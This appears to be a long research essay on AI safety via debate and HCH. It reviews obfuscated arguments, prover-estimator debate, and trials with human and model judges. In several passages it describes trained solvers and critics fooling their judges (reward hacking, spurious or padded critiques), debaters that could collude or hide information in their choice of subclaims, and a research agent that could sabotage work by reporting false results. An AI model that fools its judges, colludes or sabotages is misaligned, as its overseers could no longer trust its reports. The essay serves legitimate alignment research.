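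Random errors are fairly easy to fix. Suppose nine copies carry out each step, each working from a different phrasing, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million steps, so even in the bridge tree, all 1,111,111 steps would be correct 98.7% of the time. But nine copies of one person share her misconceptions, and voting doesn't help if they all believe that cracked steel is safe.

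HCH can also produce adversarial selection without an adversary. Its members may search for the plan with the best score, the program that best predicts some data, or the argument that other copies find most convincing. As with the search through 10,000 explanations, some results will pass the test for the wrong reason. If 100 copies each phrase a false argument differently and the tree keeps any version that convinces the next person, the chance of accepting it is again 63%, even though nobody lied. The more the tree relies on such searches, the more it shares debate's weakness, without an opposing debater like Bob to challenge the results.

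In the worst case, the search finds something with goals of its own. For example, a program might predict the data well because it plans ahead, and then use its predictions to steer the tree. Christiano discussed this danger in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, where "consequentialism" means this kind of goal-directed behavior. He hoped universality would prevent it. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. A universal HCH would know whatever the program inside it knew, including its plan to deceive the tree, so we wouldn't expect the plan to work. However, the definition of HCH does not guarantee that it is universal.

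### Trials with human judges

Recent trials compare debate with one-sided advice or with a judge working alone. None of those described here includes a tree of subquestions, so they can show how fallible judges cope with adversarial help but not whether HCH would have done better.

In the 2018 digit game, debate helped the judge a great deal, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. If those lies had succeeded by luck, they would have been spread more evenly across the digits, so the debaters had probably found particular weaknesses in the judge and the rules.

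People also did better with debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Roughly half the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about their topic. In the debate condition, participants then chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the comparison condition, a single AI consultant argued for one of the statements, true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

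The debate result is statistically significant, but the group started below chance. People who guessed again would have averaged about 50%, so some of the 16-point gain may not be due to the debate. When the researchers combined judges into groups and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This fits the calculation about nine phrasings, since a vote can cancel mistakes that the voters don't share. The debaters had fixed sides and hadn't trained against these judges, so the trial provides little evidence about a debater who has searched for the judges' blind spots.

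Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to testing that. They wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories, in which one side accuses the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick:

- repeating its framing from the start of the debate
- adding length
- using technical language
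- committing a logical fallacy

On average, the tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Each trick's estimated effect was between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. First, Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six language models and rewrote it until the trick persuaded at least one model and made none less convinced. This is a small-scale search for misleading phrasing, with models in place of the human judge. Second, they left the opponent's statements unchanged from the version without tricks, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The trial therefore measures how well a trick works when nobody answers it, which is closer to the first row of the table above than to the later ones.

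Some indirect evidence suggests that an answer would have helped. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But these participants noticed the trick without help and may have been better judges anyway.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but each of the four stories kept the same order throughout, so the gap could instead reflect differences between the stories. By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that taking turns can favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously.

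Trained debaters would probably find better tricks than these. Liu and colleagues told the models which tricks to use and didn't tailor those tricks to individual participants. A debater trained against a particular judge could learn which phrasings work on that judge.

### Trials with model judges

If AI systems produce more debates than people can read, models will have to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues ran their debates with eight language models as judges, with mixed results. In the tests that didn't give the models a false belief first, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance. The larger models already knew many of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debates.

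In the same trial, panels of seven model judges discussed a debate before deciding. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had a wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This result is consistent with Voudouris, Witte and Akata's earlier theoretical argument that diverse juries would be harder to exploit. It counts slightly against HCH, which consists entirely of copies of one person.

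Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much of debate's benefit comes from having an opponent, using programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two.

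Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so this was closer to a second opinion than to an adversarial debate. A person in HCH can also get a second opinion by asking a copy whether an answer is right, but the copy knows no more than the person asking, whereas the critic here was more capable than the judge.

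Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition matters for the phrasing problem, because Bob's reply can't correct a judge who summarizes it as one more opinion instead of checking it.

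None of these experiments trained the debaters, although training is what would search for a judge's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the solver model also learned to write critiques, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

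Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, while training with an answer key reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but with a critic accuracy then held up instead of declining, which matters more because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. So a further round can help under training pressure, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from a further round without that pressure.

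This is the best evidence so far that an opponent's reply can undo adversarial selection, though only for one kind of task and with a model as the judge. The result also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored length. In a similar 2026 experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues also found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words worked here, but an honest critic had to explain even a subtle flaw within them.

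## 2020 to 2026: when the debaters cannot find the flaw or explain what they know

The proofs that debate reaches PSPACE and NEXP assume that Bob can find any flaw in Alice's argument. A debater with unlimited computing power can do that, but real debaters have limits. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can exploit those limits with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false answer, with an error that neither side can locate. Such an argument can beat an honest opponent who knows the answer is wrong, even with cross-examination.

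### One false claim in a million

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument that rests on 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, small claims, exactly one of which is false. The judge could easily check any single claim. Alice splits the argument in half 20 times, and Bob picks a half each time. If he knows where the false claim is, he wins after 20 choices. If he has to guess, he would need about 727,000 debates for an even chance of reaching it.

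All Bob can honestly tell the judge is that each claim is almost certainly right but one of the million is wrong. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a true argument:

| | Alice's answer is false | Alice's answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | Every claim is right | Every claim is right |
| What Bob says | One claim is wrong, but I can't tell which | One claim is wrong, but I can't tell which |
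| What the judge finds when she checks one claim | It is right, except about once in a million debates | It is right |

A judge who believes Alice after one successful check will accept nearly every false answer of this kind, but a judge who sides with Bob will reject every true answer that needs a long argument.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks an unrelated statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then claims A, and she claims that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong. She can split each claim again with new statements B and C:

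| Alice's four claims | When the claim is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| "B implies A" implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies "A implies F" | A is true and C is true |
| "C implies 'A implies F'" implies "A implies F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Twenty levels of splitting give the million claims above.

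Their other illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. Quick tests prove it isn't prime, so it must have a factor below its square root. In a simplified version of the example, Alice says there is no factor in the lower part of that range and none in the upper part. Bob knows one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range and find the factor after about 1,024 choices.

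Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The judge would then give little weight to Bob's failure to find the flaw. The physics puzzles from their earlier trials worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could answer every puzzle with an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one.

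Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. On the final claims, the two sides' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favor the honest side. This evidence comes from a few worked examples, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors.

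Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust debate only on problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake. They expect debate to work on an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. They think many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

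### The same question in HCH

HCH works from the bottom of the tree up, so nobody in it has to refute an argument that someone else chose. A person who knows a good primality test can correctly determine whether RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the arithmetic among her copies. The breakdown into ranges comes up only if she thinks of it herself.

If she does, a large enough tree still gets the right answer, because one of the copies checks the range with the factor in it. But a tree of realistic size may never reach that range. With a million people at the bottom, each testing a million numbers, HCH would cover 10<sup>12</sup> of roughly 10<sup>308</sup> candidates, so a careful person at the top would have to say she didn't know.

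Obfuscation doesn't affect debate's ideal either, since an optimal Bob knows the factor. So it doesn't make the two ideals differ, but it limits how closely real models can approximate either. Barnes and Christiano describe it as a possible limitation of amplification as well as debate.

In the discussion of the post, Barnes explained that the problem occurs in amplification when the human breaks a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Suppose the human divides the candidate factors of RSA-2048 into a million ranges, and the model answers "no factor" for each. The model is right about 999,999 of them, but its one mistake leads to the false conclusion that the number is prime. Random checks would almost never find the mistake, and distinguishing this tree from a good one can require expanding the whole tree.

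In debate, a dishonest Alice chooses the bad breakdown because it wins, whereas in amplification the human picks it by accident. She would have a chance to try something else if the model flagged questions it couldn't answer.

### Knowledge that models learn from data

Obfuscation is hardest to handle when a debater's real reasons for a belief don't resemble an argument the judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between working something out step by step and learning it from patterns in data. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't. She can be justified in being 90% sure of her answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure.

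A model that has learned a language from millions of pages of text might judge that a certain phrase is insulting. If the person in HCH doesn't speak the language, neither do her copies. In strong HCH, the copies could follow pointers to the same pages and see where the phrase occurs, which might be enough. For subtler judgments, they would have to rebuild what the model learned.

Strong HCH could do even that in principle, because its members can carry out any algorithm that stops, including the one that trained the model. But the answer would then be the trained model's, computed by people who don't understand it, and it would be hard to call this the human's enlightened judgment. Running the training algorithm would also reintroduce the danger that a search inside HCH produces a program with goals of its own.

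A debate judge can also rely on Alice's track record. Suppose native speakers have rated 1,000 other phrases, and Alice agreed with them on 960. The judge can reasonably believe her about the next phrase, though Bob can argue that it isn't like the others. Debate's verdict can therefore reflect expert knowledge that no member of the HCH tree has. But this works only if somebody can check enough similar cases, and people want debate partly for questions where nobody can do that.

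Barnes and Christiano suggest that we may need ways to trust what models learn from data, instead of verifying each conclusion in a debate. They mention "learning the prior", a proposal to search for written background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. If this worked, the people in HCH could read that knowledge and use it too.

### Doubly-efficient debate

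One reader of the post asked why the debaters couldn't write out their whole arguments in advance and let each other quote from them. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate proves theorems based on this idea.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to win with a limited amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. Their simplest protocol works like the debate in which Alice lists every answer in the bridge tree and Bob points to one. Here Alice writes out every step of a computation, including her predictions of any human judgments it needs. Even if there are a million steps, the judge asks a human at most one question. Obfuscation fails because Bob can go through all the steps himself, which takes him about as much work as it took Alice.

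The resource requirements below leave out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the computation, S is its memory in bits, and ℓ is the length of a question to the human.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| With cross-examination | T log T | ℓ log T | A fixed number |
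| With cross-examination and random human answers | K<sup>2</sup>T log T | K<sup>2</sup> + ℓ log T | K<sup>2</sup> |

Cross-examination lets the judge read only the relevant part of the transcript, so her work hardly depends on how large the computation is. Without cross-examination, the debaters halve the computation as in the PSPACE proof, and the judge has to read snapshots of its memory.

The last row covers the realistic case in which people don't always give the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and asks a model to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might predict that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice loses if the share who see a flaw is too far from 75%.

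If nobody objects, the debaters draw the answer at random with the stated probability. Each asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They then add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which is random if either number is. This addresses the 2018 worry that a dishonest Alice could choose the noise herself.

K measures how sensitive the computation is to small changes in human opinion. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The protocol saves human work only if K is well below the square root of T. If a conclusion depends on whether an odd number of a million documents are approved, K can be about a million, and the protocol saves no work.

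The number of questions is fixed but can be large. With the paper's constants, a single dispute takes about 20 million human answers when K is 1, though the constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

These theorems also cover questions where Alice must propose the solution, as long as extensive human reflection could check it. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and that the full argument is short enough to write down. When these conditions hold and the computation is an HCH tree, debate's verdict is still HCH's answer. The bridge tree would qualify because a model could plausibly predict its 1,111,111 answers, but a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> people would be too large, so the target is narrower than HCH in general.

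### A second oracle for machine intuition

Even an argument that could be written down in principle may be much too long in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. A shortcut may take a few steps, while a version that humans could judge might be as long as the training data.

Their model of this situation has two oracles, one for human judgment and one for the debaters' intuition. Each answers yes, no or "don't know", and the debaters' oracle gives every yes or no answer the human one gives, plus others. They assume that each of the debaters' intuitions can be expanded into a longer series of steps that humans can judge.

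Suppose Alice's argument takes 1,000 intuitive steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps a human can follow. The full argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out the 1,000 intuitive steps and Bob picks one. Alice expands that step, and Bob picks one of the human steps for the judge to check. She writes 2,000 steps in total. With three levels, she would write 3,000 steps of an argument that has a billion.

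Obfuscation undoes this reduction in steps. Alice can fill her transcript with confident answers to questions for which the debaters' oracle returns only "don't know". If one of the 1,000 answers is wrong and Bob can't tell which, he has to unfold all of them, which again takes a million steps.

Brown-Cohen and Irving looked for a way to let Bob show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, he can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product, which he knows and she doesn't. If the copy fails, the debate can continue with Bob's question, where he can refute her. This requires that Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows, and that Alice cannot tell them from the real ones.

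Bob can't always make up an example with a known answer. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a chosen output. Suppose the question is whether some string, combined with a given one, hashes to all zeros. To know the answer for his example, Bob would have to find such a string himself, which is the hard problem he wanted to avoid. If the target can be any output, he can pick the string first and compute the target from it.

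A reader asked why Alice's copy couldn't say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as hers, and that nobody knew how to make this precise. If the recursive protocol worked, its target would be the answer of a human tree too large to write out, which is much closer to HCH. But by assumption it would still exclude intuitions that nobody can break down into human steps.

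### Prover-estimator debate

The next proposal drops the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have him state probabilities instead. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
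3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from these probabilities shows what they imply for the question above. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and she loses if it was off in the other direction.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the bottom, they compare Bob's probability with a human's judgment, and Alice again gains or loses by the difference.

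Take an argument with ten subclaims at each of six levels and one false claim among the million at the bottom. If neither debater knows where it is, Bob says that each bottom claim is 99.9999% likely to be true. Alice picks one and says his probability is too low. In 999,999 cases out of a million she is right and gains 0.000001, and in the remaining case she loses 0.999999. On average she gains

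$$0.999999 \times 0.000001 - 0.000001 \times 0.999999 = 0.$$

So Bob can be uncertain about every claim without losing anything. Alice profits only if she knows something that his probabilities leave out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who needs not much more computation than she does and keeps her from profiting on average by lying. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely, and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could build Bob this way. The proof shows that he exists, but not that training will find him. The computation he needs also grows quickly with the number q of subclaims, by a factor of q2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten.

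Besides having a true answer, an honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim that could come up, and her argument must be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. When exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail. The conclusion might instead be that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

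The difference affects how many debates training needs. With random choices among ten subclaims at six levels, Bob needs about a million debates to hit a single hidden flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the number needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ<sup>6</sup>, which is 4,096 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10.

Three new coauthors found an error in the original stability condition and fixed it in a July 2026 revision. The corrected condition is equivalent to an existing measure called fractional block sensitivity. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this condition and presents a newer protocol.

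Stability affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. Neither an honest nor a dishonest Alice can win with an unstable argument, because the protocol doesn't distinguish between them. On the bridge question, misreading one inspection report changes the advice, so Alice would lose with the tree that HCH uses even if every answer in it were right. She could win only by finding a more stable argument, perhaps one based on several independent inspections.

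The target is therefore HCH's answer on trees whose conclusions survive small errors and whose subanswers Alice knows. On other trees, prover-estimator debate can reject an answer that HCH would give. Many mathematical proofs have such trees, since one bad step ruins the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and reserve debate for fuzzier evidence.

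Barnes admired the technical work but commented that it shouldn't much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions down. That seems right for arguments that need every step, which were the original worry, but the theorem is real progress for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

### Attempts to train it

Under the theorem, Alice will almost always answer correctly if she settles on a strategy and Bob then responds to it as well as he can. In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI summer symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training leads to this outcome. They describe their work as the first full implementation of prover-estimator debate with trained language models.

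The experiments used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge. Alice and Bob held three debates per question in each round of training, for up to 100 rounds. After every round, Bob learned to match his probabilities to the judge's verdicts, and Alice learned from her rewards after every fifth round.

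Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

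Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't guarantee that models can learn the intended behavior. They call the failures structural, not merely a result of using small models. The evidence for that is weak. A standard measure of how far Alice had moved from her starting point stayed almost flat, so the trial gives little evidence about where a debater who did learn would end up. Guan and Hou themselves list the small models, shallow debates and noisy judge as likely causes. They also never tested an obfuscated argument. The trial shows that this setup didn't work, which is useful to know before putting more resources into it, but it doesn't count against the theorem.

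The Google DeepMind trial, in which Bob criticized Alice's finished solutions, did train debaters successfully. But it didn't test obfuscation either, because nobody broke questions into subclaims and a capable critic can often find the mistake in a competition mathematics solution.

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a determined defense attorney and accept that he may lie, as long as Alice's answers improve. In practice, his critiques mixed specific objections with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. This training favors answers that survive such a critic before a particular judge. Those answers may often be true, but nothing makes them match what a tree of humans would conclude.

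### What a safety case would have to assume

In May 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, working with AISI, sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and continues training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims:

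- **The agent has become good at debate.** Training must have explored enough strategies to come close to optimal play. Guan and Hou's models fell far short of this.
- **Being good at debate makes the agent mostly honest.** This needs a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't pay, and human judges whose errors a debater can't systematically exploit.
- **The agent stays honest during use.** Continued training has to catch any drift before it does serious damage.
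- **The setting can tolerate some errors.** A few false answers must not be enough to cause a disaster.

The last claim is necessary because the guarantees only limit the average error. The theorem for prover-estimator debate limits Alice's error rate to 5ε. A smaller ε requires her arguments to be stable and her subanswers to be right on a larger share of questions. If ε were 0.1%, an agent that answered 10,000 questions could be wrong about 50 of them. The theorem doesn't limit how much harm those 50 errors could do, and a saboteur would make them where they do the most harm.

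The debaters must also really compete. Kenton and colleagues warn that two already misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a debater might hide information in its choice of subclaims, and that the full sketch still has many gaps.

The safety case doesn't require debate's verdict to match HCH's answer. An agent that honestly said "I don't know" whenever its argument was unstable would be less useful than HCH, but it would not be sabotaging anything.
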